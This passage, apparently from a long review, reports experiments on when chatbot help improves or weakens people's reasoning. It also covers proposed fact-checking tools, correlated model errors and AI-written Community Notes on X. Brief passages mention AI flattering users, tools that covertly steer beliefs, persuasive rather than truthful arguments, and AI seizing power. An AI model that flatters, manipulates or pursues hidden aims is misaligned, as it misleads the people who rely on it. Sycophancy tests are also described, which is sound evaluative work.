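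Participants had either 30 minutes or 10, which felt rushed. They could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, with all seven documents loaded, for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for faults such as fabrications and repetition. A language model marked the essays, and one of the researchers checked a sample of 100.

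| | First third | Throughout | Last third | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Documents recalled, 30 minutes (out of 7) | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than the others when they had 10 minutes, but worse ones when they had 30. This reversal is very unlikely to be chance (*p* < 0.001), but the evidence from comparisons between individual groups is weaker. With 10 minutes, early or constant access was reliably better than late access, but not reliably better than no access. With 30 minutes, no two groups' essay scores differed reliably. People with constant access did recall reliably fewer documents than people who never had the chatbot, so the claim in the paper's abstract that early access "impaired" performance is better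 supported for memory than for essays.

The groups with early and late access both worked without the chatbot for 20 of the 30 minutes, and only the order differed. Zhi and colleagues therefore suspect that the model's first replies fixed people's sense of what the question was about. Their records of what participants did support this. Without the chatbot, essays written in 30 minutes contained about two more of the person's own arguments than essays written in 10. With constant access, the extra 20 minutes added almost none (0.07 on average). People with constant access also opened fewer documents while they wrote. Yet most participants who had the chatbot from the start used it to summarise documents or clear up a detail, which most people would consider sensible, and did not ask it to write the essay or make the decision.

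Late access seemed to have one benefit. Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot at the end made as many arguments as those who never had it, but divided them more evenly between the two sides. One participant read the documents, decided and wrote the essay, then asked the chatbot for the pros and cons and added that accepting the offer would bring immediate financial relief. Of the 48 people in this late-access group, 15 made their essays more balanced while they had the chatbot. More balance is not always better, because a good essay favours one side when the evidence does. A late sentence about the other side also does not show that the writer reconsidered.

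Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the chatbot schedules. A survey would have missed the reversal altogether.

### Commenting on the user's own plan

With late access, people have to ask for criticism themselves. A tool can instead require a plan and then respond to it. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compares two investment assistants, both based on GPT-4o. RecommendAI has a button that returns a list of funds to buy or sell. ExtendAI asks users to write down what they plan to do and why. The model then inserts comments in the text on risks, overlaps and other points the user may have missed. It is instructed not to recommend particular funds, though it occasionally did so during development.

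The 21 participants, 18 of whom had invested in such funds, built a portfolio from 31 funds on a simulated trading platform. They first chose funds alone, then revised the portfolio once with each assistant, in random order.

| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Funds examined, out of 31 | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Countries added to the portfolio | 2.3 | 3.0 |

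ExtendAI took twice as long, and writing the plan accounted for nearly all of the extra time. People looked at more funds, but the model's comments may not be the main reason, because anyone who has to defend a choice in writing has a reason to compare options first. Separating the two effects would require a third version that asks for a plan but returns no comments.

The gain in quality is small and uncertain. The number of countries added varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of nearly 6 for ExtendAI, and the researchers ran no significance tests. Holdings became somewhat more balanced across countries with ExtendAI, but slightly less so across industries than with RecommendAI. Diversification is also only a proxy for a good decision.

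*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), a companion paper, adds that people made fewer trades with ExtendAI and seemed to feel the decisions were more their own. With RecommendAI, they tended to blame the AI when the results disappointed them. The researchers think help is most useful when a person has a rough idea but is still weighing the pros and cons. An earlier recommendation can help someone get started, but may make them stick to the model's idea. The results of the essay experiment with early access fit this view, although a rushed user may have no time to form a rough idea first.

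### Objections in place of answers

*AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024) argues that AI should act as a "provocateur" that criticises people's work and may even question whether the work is worth doing. On this view, a provocation can be useful even if it is wrong, because its purpose is to make the person think.

*It makes you think* (2025) reports a test, with 24 people, of a system that helps users draw up shortlists. The model suggests factors for comparing the candidates, and short texts called provocations appear beside its suggestions, offering criticisms and alternatives. For example, if a company is choosing a town for a new office, the model might suggest comparing the number of graduates who live in each. A provocation might be that this favours large cities, and that the company could compare graduates' share of the population instead.

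The researchers found signs that the provocations led people to reflect on their own thinking and to think critically in several ways, from understanding the material to evaluating it. These qualitative findings do not show that anyone chose a better shortlist, and the researchers leave measuring the effect to later work.

They also report that people's reactions depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much they knew about it, whether they felt responsible for the outcome and whether they could act on the objection. A user can't act on a warning that a list "may be biased", but the objection about graduates comes with a remedy, and someone who knows the towns can judge whether it applies.

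A model that critiques plans should also object selectively. If it objects to every plan, its objections are no evidence that a particular plan is flawed. A fluent objection to a good decision can also do harm. Similarly, in Si and colleagues' experiment, showing people explanations for and against each claim led them to reject more correct verdicts. Most of the professionals Chang and colleagues consulted preferred direct recommendations, so people may stop using a tool that only asks questions and raises objections.

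### What remains without the tool

People may do well with a tool and still learn little from it, so measuring what they learned requires testing them without it. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, ran such a test in a university course on discrete mathematics, where students have to write proofs.

Their system had two parts. One was a chatbot based on GPT-4o and instructed to ask guiding questions and give partial hints. The other reviewed proofs. It responded only after a student submitted an attempt, then highlighted faulty passages and commented on them. Students could not converse with it.

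The researchers randomly assigned 155 students to get both parts after either the first or the second midterm exam, and 145 finished the study. Between the midterms, the group with early access scored 2.7 points higher on homework (*p* = 0.026), after adjustment for earlier homework. The difference disappeared once everybody had access. Students could not use AI in the exams, and the groups' exam scores did not differ reliably. On the second midterm, the group with early access scored 2.3 points lower (*p* = 0.134).

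The second midterm is the fairer test, because both groups had used the system by the third. The 95 per cent interval, calculated from the *p*-value, runs from roughly 5 points lower to 1 point higher for the group with access. A small benefit is still possible, but a gain as large as the one on homework looks unlikely. Both groups could use other AI tools outside exams, so the comparison estimates only the effect of adding this system to whatever tools students already had.

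Students who sent the chatbot more messages did worse on the third midterm, even after adjustment for their confidence and earlier results, while use of the proof reviewer had no detectable link with exam scores. But the researchers warn that struggling students may turn to a chatbot more often. Nobody assigned students to one part or the other, so the experiment cannot show that the chatbot harms learning or that making students write a proof first protects it.

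The study shows that instructing a chatbot to withhold answers is a weak safeguard. The model followed its instructions in all 80 sessions the researchers checked, but some students kept pressing for the solution. A hint at each step can spare a student most of the planning, even if the chatbot never states the result.

Other research supports trying first. Zhi and colleagues cite an experiment in mathematics teaching by Kumar and others, in which a model's explanations improved later test scores most when students had attempted the problems beforehand. In another experiment, by Qin and others, people who got a model only in the second half of a creative writing task had more original ideas than people who had it throughout. Shaw and Nave also mention studies of endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to an AI became worse at diagnosis without it.

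### Friction when the model is usually right

Forcing costs more as models improve, because it makes people doubt right answers along with wrong ones. Suppose that a model is right with probability *q*. If forcing raises the user's accuracy by *a* when the model is wrong and lowers it by *b* when the model is right, it improves accuracy overall only if

(1 − *q*) × *a* > *q* × *b*

In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, *a* was 19 points and *b* about 5. With these values, forcing stops helping overall once the model is right more than 79 per cent of the time (19/24). The table shows what would happen if people treated a better AI the same way.

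| AI right | Suggestion at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 56% | 57% |
| 90% | 66% | 63% |
| 98% | 71% | 66% |

The exact threshold is unreliable because the estimate of *b* is so rough. If the true loss were 2 points, forcing would help until the model was right about 90 per cent of the time. But whatever the value of *b*, forcing stops helping once the model is accurate enough. The logic questions show a similar pattern. If 90 per cent of the advice that people disagreed with had been right, they would have made the right choice about switching 64 per cent of the time with plain advice, 59 per cent with the answer withheld and 70 per cent with the disclaimer.

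The added time makes forcing even harder to justify. A 30-second wait on each of 100 questions adds 50 minutes. If the model gets two of them wrong and forcing fixes 19 per cent of errors, the user will correct fewer than one on average.

Whether forcing helps also depends on what the user knows. On the questions that the simulated AI got wrong, people without any AI found the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time, so participants often had relevant knowledge that forcing could bring out. Someone who asks whether two medicines interact may have no idea, and making them answer first would then produce a guess. A source to read would help them more.

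To limit friction, Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where a system predicts that it will improve the decision. This is difficult to predict because the system must identify when the model is likely to be wrong and the user right. Zhi and colleagues suggest an easier approach, asking people at the start how much time they have. Someone with ten minutes would get help immediately, while someone with an hour would get a prompt to write down some first thoughts.

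ChatGPT's study mode asks guiding questions instead of giving direct answers. Users have to turn it on themselves, which avoids annoying people who only want a quick fact but probably misses those who would gain most. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Such people may see little reason to turn on a mode that slows them down. Making the mode compulsory might not work either, since users could easily switch to a chatbot without it.

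The calculations above cover only right and wrong answers, but the essay experiment also found other harms. People who had the chatbot from the start read less, remembered less and added fewer ideas of their own. They were probably not misled by false claims, because Zhi and colleagues never saw the chatbot misrepresent a document in their own tests. A more accurate model might therefore not prevent these harms.

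Whether reading the documents first matters depends on what the work is for. Over 30 minutes, the chatbot's replies to people with constant access contained 6.7 valid arguments on average, while essays by people who never had access contained 5.1. If the city needs only a list of arguments, the model could supply it. But a councillor who has to answer residents' questions at the next meeting needs to know what was in the documents, so they are worth reading first however good the model is.

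## The argument that better tools would improve collective epistemics

Most of the residents whom that councillor answers to will never open the documents. They depend on what politicians, journalists and companies tell them, and increasingly on what a language model makes of it. Epistemics means how people form beliefs and how well those beliefs track the truth, and collective epistemics is the same for groups and societies. Some researchers and tool builders think that AI could improve it a great deal. Their argument runs like this:

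1. AI tools make it cheap to check claims.
2. Once checking is cheap, people do it, or someone does it for them.
3. People who make false or misleading claims get caught and pay a price.
4. Honesty therefore becomes the better policy.
5. Groups with more honest information make better decisions, including decisions about AI.

Ought made the first part of the argument in April 2022, when a commenter asked whether Elicit might make careless organisations more competent. Ought replied that Elicit would help them reason better, and hoped that people would use good reasoning if it became easy enough to get. In 2023 Elicit warned that easily available machine thinking would not be good by default, because training can reward reasoning that only looks good.

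Lukas Finnveden (2024) adds in *Project ideas* that AI could investigate hard questions far more thoroughly than people can now. Researchers can also control what an AI has read, so they can test whether its methods find the right answers to questions it has never seen.

The claim about honesty comes from *Design Sketches*, published in December 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI. Forethought promoted the sketches in February 2026 as part of a larger series, *Design sketches for a more sensible world*.

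These people know each other well. Forethought thanks Finnveden and Elicit's Stuhlmüller for their comments, and Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* describes a one-day event for building such tools that both men attended. One of the hosts told the 40 or so participants that nearly everyone who cared about the field might be in the room. Agreement among these people therefore supports the argument less than agreement among several unconnected groups would.

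### Four proposals

Forethought sketches five tools. The most developed would extend X's reader-written context notes to the rest of the internet.

Rhetoric highlighting would mark misleading passages as people read. A program splits a text into claims, including implied ones, and retrieves the relevant parts of any works the text cites. Classifiers then check for faults such as selective quotation, insinuation or loaded language. The program estimates how serious each fault is and shows only those worth the reader's attention. In the invented sentence "Creatine, which experts link to kidney damage, is flooding our schools", the tool might underline "link to", with a note that the cited source describes a single patient, and "flooding", because the article gives no sales figures. Writers could also run the tool on their drafts before publishing.

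Reliability tracking would rate people and organisations. A program collects their public statements, samples and dates the claims, and sorts them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A model compares the factual claims with primary sources, the predictions with what happened, and the promises with what the person or organisation did. Users see a rating for each type of claim and can check how the program reached it.

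In Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, based on an October 2025 talk, Stuhlmüller imagines such a rating beside every name on X. It might describe someone as fairly truthful but prone to overhyping some AI developments, based on 300 checked claims. If 80 per cent of those claims hold up, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. If only 20 of them are about AI, the margin for that subject is about 18 points. A rating for each topic therefore needs a long record, which many people don't have.

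Provenance tracing would follow a claim back to the data. A program would split documents into single claims, follow their citations, infer missing links and estimate how reliable each link is. If three news articles took the same figure for job losses from one press release, for example, a reader would discover that the figure had one source, not three. Forethought concedes that errors could accumulate when a model repeats these steps many times.

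The last proposal is a set of public tests for AI systems, which Forethought calls epistemic virtue evals. In a "flip test", the tester asks a model to judge two descriptions of a dispute that differ only in which company did what. If the model judges its own developer more favourably, it is biased. Swapping the user's stated opinion in the same way tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In a "pedantic mode" test, a program lists every claim a careful reader could take from an answer and checks each one. Forethought expects few people to look up the results, but hopes that journalists will and that developers will improve what they can measure.

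### What the checking would cost

Forethought estimates the cost of rhetoric highlighting for someone who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each page. If the tool makes five calls to a model for every sentence, and each call uses 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), an hour of reading takes

30 × 20 × 5 × 1,000 = 3,000,000 tokens

At 2025 prices this would cost at least a dollar, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. Forethought thinks five calls per sentence is probably excessive, but still considers the tool too expensive for most people to leave running all the time.

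But readers can share the cost. If an hour's reading costs $30 to check, or $1 a page, the cost per page is a hundredth of a cent per reader for an article with 10,000 readers and 5 cents per reader for a local council report with 20. Widely read text would therefore get checked first. Forethought estimates that assessing a person's whole track record might cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars. Many people could use the result.

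Processing the text is already affordable, but the resulting check may still be wrong. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought points out that AI has become good at writing code partly because it is easy to find out whether code works. Forecasts also eventually turn out to be clearly right or wrong. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a paragraph is misleading, so a tool that flags misleading paragraphs is harder to evaluate and improve.

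At the hackathon, a team from Elicit took about eight hours to build a prototype that checks scientific papers for errors serious enough to justify retraction, and tried it on 100 papers. In his opening speech, Stuhlmüller said the key challenge was finding evidence that a tool improves people's thinking and is not just "a fun UI with knobs".

### Whether anyone would check

Experiments with individual users give little support to the idea that people will check a model's output once checking is easy. Opening a link takes a second or two, yet most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened one. PaperTrail lowered researchers' trust in the model but did not clearly change how much they edited, so a tool may make people more doubtful without changing what they do.

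Some people may also not be trying to find out what is true, and making claims easier to check does not help someone who doesn't want to check them. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter suggests that getting people to want accuracy could be most of the task. When people feel threatened, or find it too hard to tell what is true, they may repeat claims to show loyalty to their group.

But a society needs far fewer people to check claims than these experiments might suggest. If one reader in 1,000 checks a claim, an article with 10,000 readers will almost certainly get at least one check (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995), while an article with 100 readers has only about a 10 per cent chance. For widely read claims, the difficulty is getting one reader's findings to everyone else.

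To get around this, Forethought suggests that platforms and browsers could display the results by default, or experts could use the tools and pass on what they learn. Forethought compares the second approach to weather satellites, which improve the forecasts everyone uses although almost nobody looks at the satellite data. Both approaches seem more realistic than expecting millions of people to install a fact-checker. They still require the audience to respond, because a warning that readers see but don't act on has no consequences for the author.

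### When a false claim stops paying

Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changing what people say in the first place. If they know that lies will make them look bad, they will lie less. In the simplest version of this idea, a false claim stops paying when

*e* × *P* > *G*

where *e* is the chance of exposure, *P* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from the claim. Suppose a company can earn an extra $100,000 by exaggerating what its product does.

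| Chance of exposure | Penalty if exposed | Average penalty | Does the claim pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500,000 | $25,000 | Yes |
| 30% | $500,000 | $150,000 | No |
| 30% | $50,000 | $15,000 | Yes |
| 100% | $50,000 | $50,000 | Yes |

Checking tools make false claims more likely to be exposed, but people or institutions have to impose the penalty. If the penalty is too small, even certain exposure will not deter anyone. Courts and regulators can fine a company for some false claims, and customers can leave. Investors have a reason to respond because they lose money if they believe a misleading company statement. Forethought proposes selling them assessments of such statements.

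The case is weaker in politics, where supporters may forgive a false claim that helps their side, or see the warning as an attack. Someone who posts anonymously can start again under another name. Forethought gives no data on how large the penalties would be, so this is the least supported part of its argument.

Mistakes by the tool also weaken the incentive. If it wrongly exposes honest claims with probability *f*, honest people pay the penalty too, and lying stops paying only when

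(*e* − *f*) × *P* > *G*

If a false claim has a 30 per cent chance of being exposed, an honest one has a 15 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, and the penalty is $500,000, lying raises the expected penalty by $75,000. The exaggeration is worth $100,000, so it is profitable again.

Forethought also argues that a society can settle into a stable state of either honesty or lying. When most people are honest, a lie stands out and others think it worth investigating, but when lying is common, it is unremarkable and goes unpunished.

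A toy calculation shows how a tool could move a society from one to the other. Suppose the penalty rises in proportion to the share of people who are honest, up to $500,000 when everyone is. If the chance of exposure is 30 per cent and nobody gets flagged by mistake, honesty pays only when more than two-thirds of people are already honest. If a tool raises the chance to 50 per cent, honesty pays once more than two-fifths are. A society in which half the people are honest would therefore drift towards lying without the tool and towards honesty with it. A small improvement could have a large effect, but only in a society already near the threshold.

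### Good scores without honesty

People who want a good rating can get one without becoming more reliable. Suppose a commentator makes ten bold predictions and five come true. Adding 90 safe predictions that all come true, such as one that the government will hold a budget debate, raises the success rate from 50 to 95 per cent. The commentator could also delete the failed predictions or make claims too vague to be proved wrong.

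Forethought proposes extra measures that record who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. For vague claims, it would average the score over the plausible meanings. These changes would discourage the cruder ways of gaming the score, but somebody has to decide what counts as interesting or plausible, and people will dispute those decisions.

Exact probabilities are easier to score fairly. One common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 70 per cent chance can expect to average 0.21 by reporting 70 per cent and 0.30 by claiming certainty, so honest reporting gives a better expected score. Forethought would use rules of this type to test AI systems. These rules don't stop a forecaster from choosing easy questions, so everyone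 has to answer the same ones.

In *The good, the bad and the ugly*, Forethought accepts that politicians would respond to rhetoric highlighting with subtler language. It still expects a clear improvement, because the origin of a claim is hard to fake and because removing open manipulation is worthwhile even if slippery wording spreads. The argument about provenance seems plausible. With rhetoric highlighting, however, readers may take the absence of highlights as approval, which would benefit the most skilful writers most.

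### Better decisions about AI

Finnveden thinks the stakes are highest for decisions about AI itself. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), he argues that most of the risk of AI systems seizing power comes from avoidable mistakes. Hardly anyone with power wants this, but many underestimate how likely it is. His estimate of the probability would more than halve if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. This is a personal judgement, but it explains why people who worry about AI would work on fact-checking tools.

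Forethought adds that honest societies make it harder to gain power by manipulating opinion, and easier to notice which actions could lead to catastrophe.

The commenter who questioned Ought was less optimistic, arguing that people can predict and plan for pandemics reasonably well, but important decision-makers rarely care enough to do so. Knowing about a risk also doesn't remove conflicts of interest. Two AI companies may both believe slowing down would be safer, yet carry on because each expects the other to overtake it if it slows down. Forethought's series includes tools for negotiating and verifying agreements, which address this problem more directly than better information does.

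Good reasoning tools can also help people build more powerful AI. Ought accepted that Elicit would contribute to this, but expected it to contribute more to safety.

### Tools that flatter

People may prefer an AI that agrees with them. In *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, which he labels speculative fiction, Gooen (2025) imagines AI systems that help people defend false beliefs indefinitely. Finnveden describes a milder route to the same result, in which people want AI assistants to filter out manipulation, and some also ask for protection from views they find repugnant, including some that may be right. Communities could also press their members to use such filters.

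Some experimental evidence supports the worry. Participants in a study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues gave better ratings to the model that promoted a conspiracy theory, and companies that compete for users have a reason to provide what users like.

Finnveden replies that people often choose the truth when someone presents the choice clearly. He also sees an advantage in acting early, before anyone knows which side AI-based methods will support in a controversy. At that stage both sides may agree to take the methods seriously, since each expects to be proved right. Once the answers are known, the losing side has a reason to deny that the methods work. Published tests for sycophancy would also help people find an honest assistant if they want one, but would do little for those who prefer flattery.

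### Tools that serve their owners

Anyone who controls a widely trusted checking tool can influence what millions of people believe. Forethought warns that somebody could build one that looks neutral but promotes an agenda. Conversation with a model can move people towards false beliefs as well as true ones, so a tool with a hidden aim could do real damage. Its owner could also cause harm unintentionally, as in Forethought's example of a company that trains a model partly on its own profits without considering how this might bias the answers.

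One of Forethought's two main worries is "trust lock-in". People adopt tools they trust, and adoption by others builds trust, so a mediocre early tool could become hard to replace, especially if it recommends itself and criticises its rivals. The other worry is "epistemic misalignment", in which a powerful tool steers people away from the truth on questions where nobody can check its answers. For instance, an AI trained to produce philosophical arguments that people find helpful may learn to produce persuasive ones.

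Forethought wants tools that outsiders can audit, to make capture harder, and suggests that organisations with good motives but little money could evaluate tools that richer ones build. Auditing may not be enough to win trust. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a reader objected that half the public might see even a perfectly fair model as left-wing and the other half as right-wing. The reader proposed a separate model with all its training data published, but few people could examine that much data, so most would still have to rely on experts.

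Finnveden's proposal looks more workable. Institutions with different political loyalties would each verify the same AI, or train their own AIs and check whether the answers agree. Then nobody would have to rely on the other side's experts.

It also matters who answers for a mistake. Koskinen (2023) notes in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that philosophers of science largely accept that trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. If a reliability tracker labels an honest person a liar, that person can complain to the company that runs it or sue the company, but the company may be unable to explain the model's verdict. Forethought recommends publishing the tracker's method, partly to reduce the risk of lawsuits.

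### A thousand judges who count as five

A shared tool can make each person more accurate but the group less accurate. If 1,001 people vote on a yes-or-no question, each with an independent 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 99.9 per cent of the time, because their errors mostly cancel out. If they all adopt the answer of one model that is right 90 per cent of the time, each person will do much better than before, but the majority will be right only 90 per cent of the time.

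In practice, people's errors are partly alike. If *n* equally good judges each make an estimate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. The formula follows from comparing the variance of the two averages. If a single judge's error has variance *v*, the average of the correlated judges has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, while the average of *m* independent judges has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

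A thousand judges with a correlation *r* of 0.2 count as 1,000/200.8, or about 5, independent judges. A million would also count as about 5, because the number can never exceed 1/*r*.

Language models' errors seem to be much more similar than this. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model on 50 questions, using four families of models. At that level, ten copies count as about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6 per cent of the time, with a margin of about 5 points, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single copy. The market showed no sign of the improvement that ten independent forecasters should bring.

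Using models from different companies may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. At a correlation of 0.78, three forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The paper suggests that overlapping training data and similar training methods may be responsible.

These correlations may partly reflect surprising events, because the paper measures error as the gap between the forecast and what happened, and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Two perfect forecasters who both gave every event a 70 per cent chance would have perfectly correlated errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the more general point that whether models agree too much depends on the baseline an analyst chooses. People who read the same newspapers already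 share mistakes, so a common model does harm in this way only if it makes their errors more alike.

Each organisation may still benefit from using the best available model even when the combined effect is bad. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) attributes this argument to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that shared scoring rules can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than separate, noisier judgements. The same paper describes work showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. For those tasks, a society could use a variety of models without losing accuracy.

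An interface can also have people record their own answer before they see the model's, as some forms of cognitive forcing do, so that the group keeps a set of judgements the model has not influenced. A tool that shows sources without a verdict would probably leave more room for disagreement than one that labels a claim "false".

### Trust and adoption

In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought argues that the main obstacle to building better epistemic tools is changing. A couple of years earlier, models were not good enough for many of these tools. Now some useful tools are missing mainly because nobody has done the work of building them. As AI takes over more of that work, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. The harder problems will then be getting people to trust the right tools and making sure the tools are accurate where the truth is hard to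 verify.

This would also remove an advantage that responsible organisations have. Building a good misinformation tracker currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, and Forethought thinks responsible organisations have more of both, whereas anybody can buy computing power. Forethought therefore wants good tools to win users early. It accepts that this could lock people into a bad tool, but replies that some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway.

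Forethought thinks that collective epistemics could become much better or much worse than it has ever been. AI could flood the internet with plausible falsehoods and fake evidence, and people who rely on it may lose the habit of thinking critically. Inaccurate output can also end up in the training data of later models. Forethought argues that distortion campaigns used to need many willing helpers and tended to provoke opposition, but automation makes them easier to sustain.

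Stuhlmüller suggests that only 6 to 12 months could pass between AI starting to automate AI research and the arrival of superintelligence, and he would like these tools to be well on their way into use by then. He says helping with adoption might be the most important contribution anyone can make.

Elicit's history suggests where the demand is. In 2022, Ought hoped that Elicit would help people reason well when they lacked the expertise, time or energy to do it alone. Stuhlmüller's profile at the Foresight Institute now lists life sciences as the company's focus, and in April 2026 Elicit reported more than 500 conversations with leading drug companies and outside advisers.

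A drug company will pay for careful checking because one badly supported claim can lose it a great deal of money, but a voter who believes a false statistic usually loses nothing they would notice. Tools for voters will therefore probably have to be free and built into something people already use, as context notes were on X.

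## Shared tools that have been tried: context notes and group statements

Community Notes, a programme on X (formerly Twitter), places short context notes written by users under posts, so anyone who sees the post also sees the note. It began as a pilot in January 2021, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems. According to X, its staff cannot edit the notes, and a note appears only if enough contributors "from different points of view" find it helpful.

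### How X selects notes

Contributors rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. If X simply averaged the ratings, the political side with more raters could decide which notes appear. Its published algorithm instead treats each rating as the sum of four terms, as *Community Notes by X* explains:

rating = general level + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

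The general level is how favourably people rate notes overall, and leniency is how much more favourably a particular rater rates them. The program has no information about raters' politics. It looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, and people who tend to disagree about notes end up with opposite viewpoint numbers. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that in practice left-leaning raters get negative numbers and right-leaning raters get positive ones. X shows a note if its helpfulness passes a threshold.

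In a simplified example, the general level is 0.3, every rater has a leniency of zero, viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right, and the threshold is 0.4.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from each left-leaning rater | 1 | 1 |
| Rating from each right-leaning rater | 0 | 0.5 |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

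For note A, the terms add up to 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for raters on the left and 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for raters on the right. If 90 of its 100 raters lean left, 90 per cent of its ratings are "helpful". But the same numbers reproduce every rating, so its helpfulness stays at 0.2 and X doesn't show the note.

The algorithm also pulls every note's helpfulness score towards zero, most strongly when the note has few ratings. Suppose the pull weighs as much as two ratings. With equal numbers of raters from each side, note B scores 0.45 × 6/8 ≈ 0.34 after six ratings, which is too low for it to appear, and 0.45 × 60/62 ≈ 0.44 after sixty. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by members of X's own Community Notes team, puts the practical minimum for a note to appear at ten ratings.

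Agreement between people who usually disagree is some evidence that a note is true, because a note that appeals to only one side will fail. But both sides can share a mistake and approve a false note, or one side can block a true note because they resent it. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Allen and others judged 97 per cent of the notes they examined about COVID-19 and vaccines to be entirely accurate. That is reassuring, though the study covers a subject with plenty of authoritative sources and predates AI writers.

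Organised groups can also interfere with the ratings. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) describes a note that corrected a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and appeared about three hours after the post. The poster then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and about a day later it lost its "helpful" status. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that once the algorithm has accounted for viewpoint, it gives every rater equal influence, so a careless rating counts as much as a careful one.

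### Whether notes slow false posts

Two studies cited by Miller and colleagues suggest that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts. Slaughter and others found 46 per cent fewer reposts after a note appeared. Chuai and others estimated that notes reduced spread by 62 per cent on average and raised the odds that the author would delete the post by 103 per cent. If one author in twenty would have deleted such a post anyway, about one in ten would do so with a note. Some authors evidently mind being corrected, which gives modest support to the idea that exposure makes false claims less attractive.

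The 46 per cent reduction applies only to reposts made after the note appears. If half of a post's reposts have already happened by then, the note cuts the total by 23 per cent, and if four-fifths have happened, by 9 per cent. The studies measured sharing and deletion, so they do not show how many readers changed their minds.

### AI writers under human approval

Faster notes would therefore help. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose notes. X supplies these programs with posts that users have flagged by requesting a note or by asking Grok, X's chatbot, whether the post is true. A new program first has to pass automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95 per cent must have working links, at least 98 per cent must be free of abuse, and a model trained on past ratings must score enough of them as likely to be helpful.

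After that, the writer's notes are labelled as AI-generated and go to the same human raters as everyone else's. X sets a daily limit on submissions based on the writer's "hit rate", which is its notes rated helpful minus those rated unhelpful, divided by all its recent notes with enough ratings to count. A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows 500. By June 2026, 65 accounts had begun the process, 32 had published notes for rating and 19 were still active.

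X runs the largest AI writer, the Community Writer. It uses Grok 4.20 and a version of Grok trained to write notes. In 28 days of June 2026, about 683,000 posts reached the widest of its four feeds. A filter kept about 117,000 that seemed likely to get an approved note, and the models drafted notes for 77,000 of them. Further filters let through notes on about 9,000 posts, and raters approved notes on 946 of those. The Community Writer also checks the ratings as they arrive and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

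These filters save volunteers' time, but they select for approval. The first is trained on which posts ended up with an approved note, so it may drop posts on which the two sides rarely agree. Raters may then never see a true and important note about such a post.

### Number, speed and approval

AI programs became the main source of visible notes in less than a year. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis of X's public data by the think tank R Street, counts 93 AI notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. AI notes made up 13.9 per cent of the notes that X showed between September and March. According to the news site Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of the notes shown in the first three weeks of May 2026. Miller and colleagues attribute 52 per cent of those shown in June to the Community Writer alone. They also report that X showed 86 per cent more notes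 a day in September 2026 than a year earlier.

The public data also show how often raters approve AI notes. R Street's analysis covers all notes from September 2025 to March 2026. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers February to May 2026. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026, using Grok-4-fast for research and GPT-5-mini for writing. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

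| Share of notes that X showed | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| R Street, all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
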